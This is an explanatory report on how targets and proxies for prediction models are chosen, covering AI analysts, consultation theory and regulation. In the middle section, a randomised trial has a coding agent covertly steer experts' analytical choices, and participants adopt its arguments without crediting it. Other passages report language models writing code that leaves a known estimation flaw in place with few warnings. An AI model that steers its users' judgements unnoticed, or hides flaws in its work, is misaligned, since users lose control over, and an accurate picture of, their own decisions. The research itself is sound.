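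The participating students worked with a survey about how the COVID-19 pandemic affected college students. In one task, the construct was whether the pandemic had harmed a respondent's mental health, and in the other, whether it had harmed their academic performance. Participants could use any one of ten recorded outcomes as the target, or join two with "or", which gave 10 + 45 = 55 candidates, such as "feels worried about mental health or feels angry while attending classes".

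For any candidate, the software immediately trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of students labelled as affected that the model correctly identified. The researchers also estimated each candidate's relevance by having a language model compare its wording with a description of the construct. They told participants to consider both measures but did not say how much weight to give each.

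The software had four versions, and each participant used two. The baseline version made no recommendations. The other three ranked the 55 candidates by relevance, sensitivity, or both. The combined ranking began with the Pareto front, the candidates that no other candidate beat on one measure without doing worse on the other. Only the relevance and combined versions displayed the relevance scores.

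Participants who could not see relevance scores chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

| Version without relevance scores | Version with relevance scores | Loss of relevance (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Relevance ranking | 1.14 |
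| Baseline | Combined ranking | 1.16 |
| Sensitivity ranking | Relevance ranking | 1.33 |
| Sensitivity ranking | Combined ranking | 1.34 |

In the baseline version, participants typically started with highly relevant targets and drifted towards ones that were easier to predict, even though the software recommended nothing. Guo and colleagues call this tendency performance bias. In return, the models gained sensitivity compared with the combined ranking, by 0.84 for the baseline and 1.13 for the sensitivity ranking.

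They do not seem to have noticed. Whichever version they used, they described their final choice as moderately relevant, and on average they said they had given similar importance to relevance and performance. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to improve a number than to keep applying a judgement they have not quantified. Displaying a relevance score gave them a second number to watch. They were also no slower with the combined ranking, taking an average of 286 seconds compared with 402 seconds with the baseline, although this difference could be due to chance.

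The researchers judged relevance with the same scores they had shown some participants, so they built a second set from the participants' own comparisons of targets and found the same pattern. A more serious limitation is that all four versions trained models quickly. The experiment therefore shows that visible relevance scores reduce the drift, but it cannot show that speed causes it. Guo and colleagues also warn that experts may pay less attention to performance figures than students do.

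Such a score would also miss some bad proxies. A language model would probably rate "was arrested for a crime" as highly relevant to "committed a crime" because the wording is so similar. To see what is wrong with arrests as a proxy, someone has to know how police decide whom to arrest.

### When a language model writes the code

Developers increasingly ask language models to write prediction code, which can leave the choice of what to estimate to the model. Zhang and Coston studied this choice under decision dependency, where past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes. They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones available in September. The tasks were to predict new reports to a child welfare hotline, patients' health-care costs and jobseekers' earnings. In each case, decision-makers needed to know what would happen without an intervention.

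The researchers used seven kinds of prompt. The simplest described the task and the data but gave no guidance about past decisions. Three others explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, with varying detail about the target. One stated the target and the necessary assumption in mathematical notation, another told the model to train only on untreated cases, and the last did both. Each model answered every prompt 30 times for each data set, which produced 9,240 responses. The table gives the percentage of responses whose code accounted for past decisions, for three of the seven prompts.

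| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Older models, plain description | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Older models, full guidance | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Newer models, plain description | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Newer models, full guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 78 percent for employment may overstate the models' ability. Zhang and Coston used a data set that is famous in research on cause and effect, and they suspect that the models had learned from that research how to handle it. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 24 of the 34 successful responses from the newer models, so an analyst's result could depend on which model they used.

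Other responses mentioned the problem but left it in the code. With no guidance, this happened in 57 percent of the newer models' responses on child welfare, 40 percent on health care and 14 percent on employment. Many of these responses included a warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without the intervention, but fewer than half of those on health care did. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation carefully would have missed the problem.

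When the researchers told the models to train only on untreated cases, just 21 percent of the newer models' responses with correct code named an assumption that this method requires, compared with 2 percent for the older models. The analyst might therefore never learn that the method fails if, for example, hotline staff acted on something they heard but did not record.

The near-perfect results with a plain description are encouraging, since an analyst needs no formulas to write one. But the description already explained how the intervention affects outcomes, so whoever writes it must know this and think it worth mentioning. Zhang and Coston also chose in advance which outcome to predict. In the health-care task, that outcome was cost, so the study did not test whether a model would question cost as a target.

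The study has some limits. The researchers assessed the code without running it, and the child-welfare and health-care records were synthetic. Another language model graded the responses, but in the main check its grades for code correctness matched one researcher's on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models.

An AI analyst's conclusions can depend heavily on its instructions, even when the question is fixed. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had language models test the same hypothesis on the same data many times, varying the model and the persona assigned in the prompt. They did this for three data sets and used an AI auditor to check each analysis for methodological errors. The estimates varied widely, and the analysts often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Changing the persona or the model shifted the distribution of conclusions,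 even among the analyses that passed the audit.

Here the researchers had specified the quantity to estimate, so the differences came from other choices, such as which variables to include. A developer who looks at only one of these analyses sees a sound method and a definite answer, and cannot tell that another persona might have led to the opposite answer. Running many analyses would reveal the disagreement but would not settle which choices suit the purpose.

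### When an agent recommends the target

People might expect an expert to make the important choices even when working with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial at Anthropic. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to expand the program or end it.

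The participants made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The others were about the comparison method, which farms to include and how to weight them. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to the German news site KIberblick (*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

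The participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report a figure of 92 percent for the choice of outcome measure, the decision closest to choosing a target variable. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

These choices affected the final advice. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations from the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also had a random preference about the recommendation itself, but its effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. The agent may therefore have influenced the recommendation mostly through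 the earlier choices about what to measure and how.

The participants' accounts often did not reflect this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. A colleague reviewing those justifications would have found good reasons for each choice and little sign that the participant might have argued the opposite if the coin had landed the other way.

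The trial does not show that the participants chose badly, since both options were defensible each time. It also does not show which participants the agent persuaded and which went along with it to save effort. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That is a weakness, but the coin flip made a difference of 72 percentage points to the participants' analytical choices, and late registration is unlikely to explain an effect that large.

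The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without the AI agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with the agent, at 65 minutes rather than 90. A manager could reasonably want analysts to use the agent for these reasons, even though its preferences determined what they measured.

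It is less clear whether expertise protects people. 凤凰网 reports that neither experience nor self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. But *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test, and found that experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, though they finished less of the test. Participants who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The two results may be compatible, because expertise can help someone recognise an invalid solution but may offer less protection against an honest argument for one of two valid options.

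Outside the trial, the agent's preference is not randomized across analysts, so if many teams use the same model, they may all receive the same advice about what to measure. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn this could create a false consensus. They suggest that agents should present the best arguments for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first may not be enough, since many participants in the trial abandoned a view they already held once the agent disagreed.

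## Why might outsiders notice assumptions that developers miss?

The philosopher Helen Longino gives a reason to distrust agreement among teams that take the same advice about what to measure, even though it can look like confirmation. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she argues that data support a conclusion only through background assumptions that connect the two. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, she gives the example of a hormone that is correlated with a certain behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if scientists assume that hormones regulate such processes and are not mere by-products of them. Similarly, high sales are evidence of a good employee only if the employer assumes that everyone had an equal chance to sell.

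People usually take shared assumptions for granted. If one scientist holds an odd assumption, colleagues who don't share it are likely to object. Nobody objects to an assumption that everyone shares, and Longino adds that it may even grow stronger because it seems to have survived criticism. For example, the health-care algorithms were designed to predict cost, and the Society of Actuaries also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so a good result made cost look like a sounder target.

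Longino's remedy is criticism from outside the community. She calls an assumption justified in a narrow sense if it survives criticism from every perspective within the community, and in a broad sense if it also survives criticism from those outside. If an outsider shows that an assumption lacks firm support, she thinks people should hold it with less confidence, but they need not give it up unless it conflicts with data, values or goals they accept. For example, a saleswoman who points out that sales are one measure among many gives the employer a reason to defend choosing that measure, but does not refute the choice.

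### Testing a consultation against Longino's conditions

Longino sets four conditions a community must meet for criticism to be effective. She had scientific communities in mind, and a consultation is much briefer. Suppose a firm building the hiring model invites a dozen recruiters, sales staff and former applicants to a two-hour workshop. The participants sign a confidentiality agreement, look at the proposed target and comment on it. The developers take notes and decide later.

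Her first condition is publicly recognized forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. The workshop is a forum, but it is private and covers only what the firm puts on the agenda. If the developers present a finished model and ask whether its scores are easy to read, the choice of sales may never come up.

Longino also requires uptake, which means that beliefs must change over time in response to criticism, not just that dissent is tolerated. The workshop is weak on uptake because it ends before the developers decide anything, so the participants cannot tell whether their comments made a difference. The firm could record each objection next to the decision it concerns and tell the participants what changed. It would not have to accept every objection, but if none ever changed a decision, the consultation would fail this condition.

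Another condition is that people share public standards for judging claims. Under these standards, a community must answer criticism that bears on its goals but can ignore the rest. Suppose someone complains that a firm's managers give the best accounts to their friends. The firm can dismiss the complaint if its stated goal is to predict sales accurately, but must answer it if the goal is to find people who would do the job well. Longino holds that people may also criticise the standards themselves, by appealing to other standards that they accept for the time being. So participants need to know what the model is for and be allowed to dispute that purpose.

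The remaining condition is equality of intellectual authority, which Longino later calls "tempered" equality. Agreement must not come from economic or political power or from leaving out dissenting views, but not everyone needs equal authority on every subject. A statistician can reasonably overrule a salesman about calibration and defer to him about how managers hand out accounts. The workshop falls well short of this condition because the firm chooses the participants, some of whom would have to criticise their own employer. Publishing the objections and letting participants add to the agenda would help, but any consultation leaves the final decision with the developers, so it can meet the condition only in part.

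### Standpoint theory

Longino explains why developers need critics with different assumptions, but not which critics to look for. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from Marxist ideas about class, offers some guidance. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, starts from a problem much like Longino's. When different observers repeat an experiment, their differing values tend to show up as differences in their results, but scientific method has no procedure for finding the values they all share. Harding therefore recommends starting research from the lives of people at the bottom of a social hierarchy, because those lives raise questions that do not occur to people at the top.

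One example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of looking after bodies and homes, and the better they do it, the less the men who benefit notice that it is work, so it comes to seem natural. Someone who starts from women's daily experience will ask why this work falls to them and how that affects the rest of society. Similarly, a manager whose spouse takes the children to school may see lateness as a character flaw and may never wonder what else a record of late arrivals measures.

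Harding thinks the lives of disadvantaged people supply problems and research agendas, "not the solutions", which may lie in what powerful people do. This is a weaker claim than critics often suppose she makes. She also thinks anyone can start from such lives, as Hegel did when he analysed slavery from the slave's position without having been a slave. A developer could therefore learn some of what matters by reading, and consultation is useful for what nobody has written down.

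In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) describes how a low social position can give someone better evidence. Her main example is Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a detective novel by Barbara Neely. Blanche's rich employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there. She has to judge their motives quickly and accurately to stay safe, and she has no stake in their view of themselves, so she works out who committed the murder.

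A novel cannot show that this happens in real life, but Wylie also describes a real case. Research on gender in archaeology came largely from women, who challenged sexist assumptions in nearly every active area of the discipline. Yet almost half of the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, said they had no affiliation with feminism. Wylie suggests that being women in a male-dominated field was enough to make them notice questions that others missed. The timing is consistent with this, since they belonged to the first generations of archaeologists that were more than 20 percent women, but it does not rule out other explanations.

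Wylie argues that disadvantaged people do not automatically know more. She distinguishes a social location, a person's place in a system of power, from a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of how that place affects what one knows. People have to work to achieve a standpoint. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that some marginalized people sincerely accept the ideologies that oppress them, which would be hard to reconcile with automatic insight. Disadvantage also cuts people off from information. Wylie's example is factory workers who know exactly how managers extract more work from them but may not know why the owners moved the factory to their district. Similarly, a rejected borrower knows how the refusal affected them but not which target or cutoff produced it.

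A common objection to standpoint theory is that it treats groups as uniform, when a wealthy woman and the woman who cleans her house may have little experience in common. *Standpoint Then and Now* cites Spelman's 1990 work for this kind of objection and reports that some supporters have since restated the theory in terms of individuals. In this version, a person's social location affects the evidence they can get, the skills they develop and the experiences they are likely to have. Harding had already written that there is no typical woman's life and that women's lives are in some respects opposed to each other. Wylie treats which features of a person's position matter for a given question as something to investigate.

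These replies answer the objection, but they make the theory less useful for choosing whom to consult. A firm cannot assume that one woman speaks for women in general. At the two brokerages Madden studied, a male assistant who processed account transfers might have known far more about how managers reassigned a departing broker's accounts than a woman hired the previous week.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

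Outsiders may also disagree with developers about which mistakes matter most. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists cannot avoid this question. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting a hypothesis a form of inductive risk.

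Some simple algebra shows how this affects a model. Suppose a child-welfare hotline has to decide whether to investigate a report, and the probability that the child is in danger is p. Let M be the harm done by missing a child in danger and F the harm done by investigating a family needlessly. Investigating does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the developers think a missed child is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the hotline should investigate whenever the predicted risk is above 10 percent. If they think it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25 percent. A family at 15 percent would be investigated under the first ratio but not the second, however accurate the prediction is.

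One objection is that developers can report the probability and leave the threshold to someone else. Rudner replies that reporting a probability of 15 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 15 percent, which again requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts the criticism of Rudner's argument but defends the same conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

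Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, shows that the problem can arise when people label data, well before anyone sets a threshold. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks leaving people unprotected. An industry-sponsored review made dioxin look less dangerous, and people used it to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Annotators who label training data make the same kind of choice whenever their instructions tell them how to treat doubtful cases.

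Douglas wants scientists to weigh the consequences of errors themselves, and she argues that leaving this to outside overseers would do more harm than good. The case for consulting the people who would suffer from the errors therefore needs a further premise, such as that people tend to underestimate harms that fall on others. That premise is plausible for the hotline. A mother who lost her job because of an investigation can tell the developers something about F that they may not know. But she also has an interest in a high threshold, and the child who might be in danger is unlikely to be at the meeting. She has a good claim to be heard, but not to set the threshold alone.

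### What a second judge adds

Statistics gives a more exact reason to look for people who make different mistakes. Suppose two judges estimate the same quantity, such as the percentage of inaccurate benefit claims that are dishonest. Each judge's errors have variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter, and the errors of the two judges have correlation r. If someone averages the two estimates, the variance of the error is

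(s² + s² + 2rs²) ÷ 4 = s²(1 + r)/2

The errors of two developers with similar training might have a correlation of 0.8, so averaging their predictions would reduce the error variance only from s² to 0.9s². The errors of a developer and an outsider might have a correlation of 0.4, so averaging would reduce the variance to 0.7s². These correlations are invented, although there is some evidence that programmers' errors are correlated within demographic groups.

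Adding more developers does not make up the difference. For n judges with the same correlation, the variance is

s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

As n grows, this variance approaches rs². So even a thousand developers with a correlation of 0.8 would leave a variance slightly above 0.8s², which is worse than the 0.7s² for the developer and the outsider.

The comparison assumes that the outsider is as accurate as the developer. If the outsider's errors are typically twice as large, the average of the two estimates has a variance of (1 + 4 + 1.6)s² ÷ 4 = 1.65s², which is higher than the developer's variance of s². Developers should therefore ask people about matters they know and not give every opinion equal weight.

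Averaging can reduce scatter, but not a bias that both judges share. If both overestimate dishonesty by 10 percentage points on average, their average is also 10 points too high, whatever the value of r. Comparing their estimates won't reveal the bias, because they agree on average. This example puts numbers to Harding's point about repeated experiments. If the outsider does not share the bias, averaging cuts it to 5 points. More usefully, the two judges differ by 10 points on average, which gives the developers a reason to find out why.

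All of this applies only where there is a true value to estimate. There is no such value when two people disagree about what makes a good employee, and averaging their ideals could produce a standard neither would accept.

### The dispute over Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make a bolder claim, that differences among people can matter more than their ability. They imagine agents searching for the solution with the highest value. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

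- An agent never replaces a solution with a worse one.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent can improve on the result.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

According to the theorem, if a large enough pool of agents is drawn at random, then at some team size a randomly chosen team will outperform a team of the pool's best agents. The best agents resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places.

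Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which 2,000 points in a circle each had a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward whenever a step led to a higher value. When it got stuck, the next agent continued from there. With steps of up to 12, teams of the ten best agents reached an average value of 92.56, and teams of ten random agents reached 94.53. The random teams had more varied step sizes, and their members were only slightly less able individually. In one typical run, the best agent working alone scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3.

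In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson rejects both parts of the argument. She shows that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails if different solutions can have the same value. She argues that the corrected version is trivial, and illustrates this with a die whose six faces each stand for a different agent. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every agent at least once. Keeping the best fifty results from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly give fifty copies of the best agent, which do no better than one because they all get stuck in the same place. The theorem therefore compares a team that includes everybody with a team of clones, which doesn't help an employer choose among different people. Hong and Page acknowledge that the identical agents are an artefact of their simplified version, and say that in the general version the best agents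 would be similar rather than the same.

Thompson adds that the simulation does not meet the theorem's assumptions and that it shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. When she chose teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

Singer (2019) disputes this in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, arguing that diversity does explain the result and that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. The simulation's measure is crude because it counts an agent with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, though only the order differs. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but finds her discussion of randomness valuable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*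 replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models do not reliably show whether or when it does.

That conclusion seems right, and there is another reason not to base the case for consultation on the theorem. In Hong and Page's model, all the agents agree on how good each solution is and recognize an improvement when they find one. But stakeholders who question a target often dispute what counts as an improvement. Hong and Page also warn against equating different ways of solving problems with differences in race, gender or age. They note that even where the two go together, groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust.

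### Better knowledge and the right to a say

Hong and Page's work has also influenced political theory. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) explain in *Diversity and Democracy* that people have typically taken it to support democracy over government by experts. The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses such results to argue that including everyone makes a group more likely to reach good answers under the right conditions. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the theorems she relies on assume a certain level of ability and knowledge, so they cannot show that including everyone is enough.

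Landemore makes an epistemic argument for participation, namely that it improves knowledge. A democratic argument for consultation is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, even if the developers would have reached the same decision without them.

The epistemic and democratic arguments for consultation can support inviting different people. A retired call screener may know exactly what the hotline's records leave out, so the epistemic argument supports inviting her, though the new model will never affect her. A father facing an investigation may have nothing to add to what other parents have already told the developers, but the democratic argument still supports inviting him. If developers could predict his objections accurately, they would learn little by asking him, but leaving him out would still deny him a say.

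A right to a say may also require more than consultation. The father could reasonably ask why the developers should keep the final decision, and explaining how carefully they considered his views would not fully answer him. But his right would not make him correct about the facts, so if the hotline's records contradict his account of how often it investigates families like his, the developers should not change the figures to satisfy him.

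If careful experiments found that consultation did not make developers' targets more accurate, the epistemic argument would be much weaker, but the father would still have a claim to be heard.

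## Who should be consulted, and what do laws and standards require?

To consult the people who know most and the people with most to lose, developers must first identify them. One guide is IEEE 7003-2024, a free standard on algorithmic bias that the engineering association IEEE (2025) published in January 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the standard encourages companies to identify the people who influence a system and those it affects. It also calls for a "bias profile", a record of the company's decisions about bias throughout the system's life.

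For the hiring model, the list might begin like this:

| Group | Influence on the model | What they could lose | What they might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales managers | Their allocation of accounts affects the sales figures | Little | How they decide who gets the best accounts |
| Recruiters | They decide how to use the scores | Some control over their work | Which good applicants the scores miss |
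| Current sales staff | Their records supply the labels | Standing, if the firm also uses the scores on them | Which accounts almost sell themselves |
| Applicants | None | A job | What their application forms leave out |
| Customers | None | Money, if the firm hires pushy sellers | Whether high sales came from good advice |

Customers are easy to forget because they don't use the model or receive a score. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the similar example of a childcare benefits system, which affects children as well as the parents who claim. The ICO adds that a system may affect members of the same group differently, so a single entry for "applicants" may be too broad. For example, an applicant returning from five years of caring for a parent has different reasons to worry about sales records than one who has just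 left university.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in *Purpose and expected benefits*, suggests that officials draw up the list of stakeholders in a workshop with a diverse team. However, the team may still overlook people, including those harmed by a biased target, if its members share the assumptions behind that target. Developers can partly correct for this by asking everyone they consult who is missing from the list.

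Most firms can't consult everyone, so they also have to rank the groups. If the employer ranks them by influence, managers come near the top and applicants at the bottom, but applicants come first if it ranks them by what they could lose. Neither ranking suits every decision. To find out whether sales figures are a fair measure, the employer should start with the people who know how the firm assigns accounts. Applicants have a stronger claim to be consulted when it decides whether to reject people automatically.

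The employer can record the ranking in the bias profile, next to the decision it was made for. A useful entry would name the groups the employer left out and explain why. If customers later complain about pushy sellers, the employer can check whether it decided against consulting customers or never thought of them.

### Public samples, affected groups and experts

Developers can draw mainly on the general public, the groups the model affects most, and experts in the field. A representative sample of the public matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and income. It can show how common an opinion is, but it may include hardly anyone the model affects.

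Suppose 2 percent of adults in a county have been the subject of a report to the child-welfare hotline. A random sample of 100 adults would include two of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent.

A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 people with experience of a report. If half the sample supports a proposal, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for the whole sample, but about 22 points for those 20 people. Even if all 20 object, they can change the overall result by only 2 points.

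Developers who want to understand those objections should therefore recruit a panel of people who have been reported. Thirty such people can describe many more consequences of an investigation than a public sample can. But if they volunteered or a charity nominated them, the share of them who hold a particular opinion is not a good estimate of the share among all reported families.

For a factual assumption, consulting people who have the evidence matters much more than consulting many people. One call screener can tell the developers what the hotline's records leave out, and they can check her account with her colleagues. A poll of 1,000 adults on the same question would only collect guesses. Experts are the obvious people to ask about medicine, statistics or how an organisation keeps its records.

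Affected people often have evidence that experts lack. Suppose a model treats missed appointments as a sign that a parent is uncooperative. A social worker who sees only the missed appointments may agree, but the parents know that the bus stopped running in the afternoon. The ICO advises organisations to engage with people who have "lived experience" because their testimony may challenge assumptions made during problem formulation. Developers would still need timetables or a survey to find out how many appointments were missed because of the bus.

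For a value judgement, whom to consult depends on who has a right to influence the decision. Taxpayers fund the payments that the British benefits algorithm checks, and any citizen might one day claim them, so it is reasonable to ask a sample of the public how many honest claimants the department may investigate to catch one cheat. A public sample is less suitable for deciding what makes a good salesperson at a private firm, because staff and customers have much more at stake than the public.

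A public sample may also underrate a harm that few of its members have experienced. The 98 percent who have never been reported to the hotline may think of an investigation as a few questions at the door. A panel of reported families can correct that impression, although those families also have an interest in fewer investigations. It therefore makes sense for the panel to describe the harm before the public sample weighs it against the danger to children. One possible method, mentioned by the ICO, is a citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence before they reach a view.

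Experts should have less say in value judgements than developers often give them. In *Fairness*, the Digital Transformation Agency recommends consulting domain experts as well as affected people about the "trade-offs and value judgments" in a definition of fairness. Developers need to know what happens to children when an agency misses a case of neglect, and a paediatrician can explain this. But her medical training does not give her a greater right than anyone else to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable.

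Developers need to split many questions before anyone can answer them. For example, "Is cost a fair target for a care program?" is partly about what patients cost and partly about what the program is for. If developers ask doctors the combined question, the doctors may give a value judgement that looks like a medical opinion.

### What official texts require

Official texts differ in how far they require developers to consult anyone. The table compares four approaches. The current wording of the EU's AI Act comes from the European Commission's *Article 10*, and the American entry covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) and NIST's report on bias.

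| Text | Is it binding? | Does it require consultation? | Does it cover the choice of target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, but not until December 2027 at the earliest | No. Developers must state assumptions and examine bias | Indirectly, through assumptions about what the data measure |
| ICO guidance | The guidance is advice on binding law | The law requires it in some circumstances | Yes, by name |
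| Australian impact assessment tool | Yes, for many federal bodies | No. It requires an assessment and recommends consultation | It covers the problem and the definition of fairness |
| NIST framework and bias report | No | No | The bias report discusses proxies |

#### The European Union

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including those employers use to select job applicants. Developers who train such systems on data must have suitable data management practices that cover design choices, labelling, and how they form assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". They must also examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

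The clause about assumptions is the most relevant to a biased target. An employer that trains a model on sales would have to state what it assumes sales measure. But Article 10 does not require consultation, so the employer could write "sales measure the quality of an employee" without showing the sentence to any salespeople. EU data protection law does require consultation, in the provision that Britain later copied, but that duty concerns the use of personal data.

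The article's data standards would not necessarily catch a bad proxy either. They require data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The American health-care algorithm was trained on cost data that could have been representative and fully accurate. A regulator would have to argue that costs were not relevant to finding patients who need care, which again raises the question of what the program is for.

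None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

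Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once it makes significant changes to the design. An employer could therefore buy a hiring model in November 2027 and use it for years to rank applicants by predicted sales. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

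The same amendment allows more developers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could do so. This data makes it easier to compare groups, but developers still have to know what to compare. In the health-care case, they needed to compare illness rather than prediction error.

#### The United Kingdom

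The ICO gives the most direct advice on targets. It tells organisations to ask whether they can observe what they want to predict or only indirect signs of it. Its example is a "good employee", whom an employer knows only through performance reviews and sales. It warns that a target may be less accurate for some groups, and that developers tend to rely on whatever is easy to quantify. It advises developers to examine whether the target is valid and to test their assumptions at every stage.

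In the guidance, problem formulation includes choosing which decisions a model can make. A lender whose model can only approve or decline loans may overlook the loan terms. It could approve a loan for a vulnerable person on terms so harsh that they cannot repay it. Consulting borrowers only about who should be approved would miss that harm.

The duty to consult comes from Article 35(9) of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law. The law requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. As part of the assessment, they must, depending on the context, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, which the ICO suggests could include trade unions. "Depending on the context" leaves organisations a good deal of discretion, and seeking views on how a firm will process personal data does not guarantee a discussion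 of what its model should predict. In its March 2023 advice, however, the ICO links the duty to assumptions made during problem formulation.

The ICO also says that people can contribute meaningfully only if they know what the system can and cannot do and what risks it carries. An organisation that adopts participatory design, in which affected people help to shape the system, should check its design choices with them and try to reconcile competing interests. The ICO recommends bringing in independent experts as well, because an organisation may not know what disadvantage looks like in every setting where it uses the system.

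#### Australia

Australian government policy requires non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally part of the national government, to assess the impact of their AI systems, with some exemptions, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance on how to use the AI impact assessment tool* (2025). The agency's *AI use case impact assessment* says they must begin the assessment during design and finish it before deployment. They can use the government's tool or an internal process that includes all its provisions. For systems already in use, they have until 30 April 2027 to decide whether the policy applies and take the necessary action.

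Officials using the tool are asked to describe the problem before they mention AI, and then to consider alternatives that do not involve it. In the agency's example, a department receives so many public submissions that its staff struggle to engage with the issues in detail. This description does not specify what a model should predict. The department might predict which submissions raise a new issue, or which ones staff would have read closely in the past. Predicting the latter could repeat the staff's habit of ignoring badly written letters.

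The sections on purpose and fairness contain no instruction for officials to justify such a target. They require a list of stakeholders and a documented definition of fairness, but only recommend consultation on that definition. An official could therefore list the people who write badly, define fairness as equal treatment of all submissions, and never ask those people whether past reading habits were a good standard.

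#### The United States

NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company that consults nobody does not breach it. The companion report on bias is more useful on the choice of target. In its draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) explain that developers often choose proxies because the data are available, and sometimes change their question to fit the data, much as CarCorp did. One of their examples is judging applicants' suitability by how far they live from the job, which could disadvantage people from certain neighbourhoods. They recommend working with new stakeholders and asking whether technology is a solution at all.

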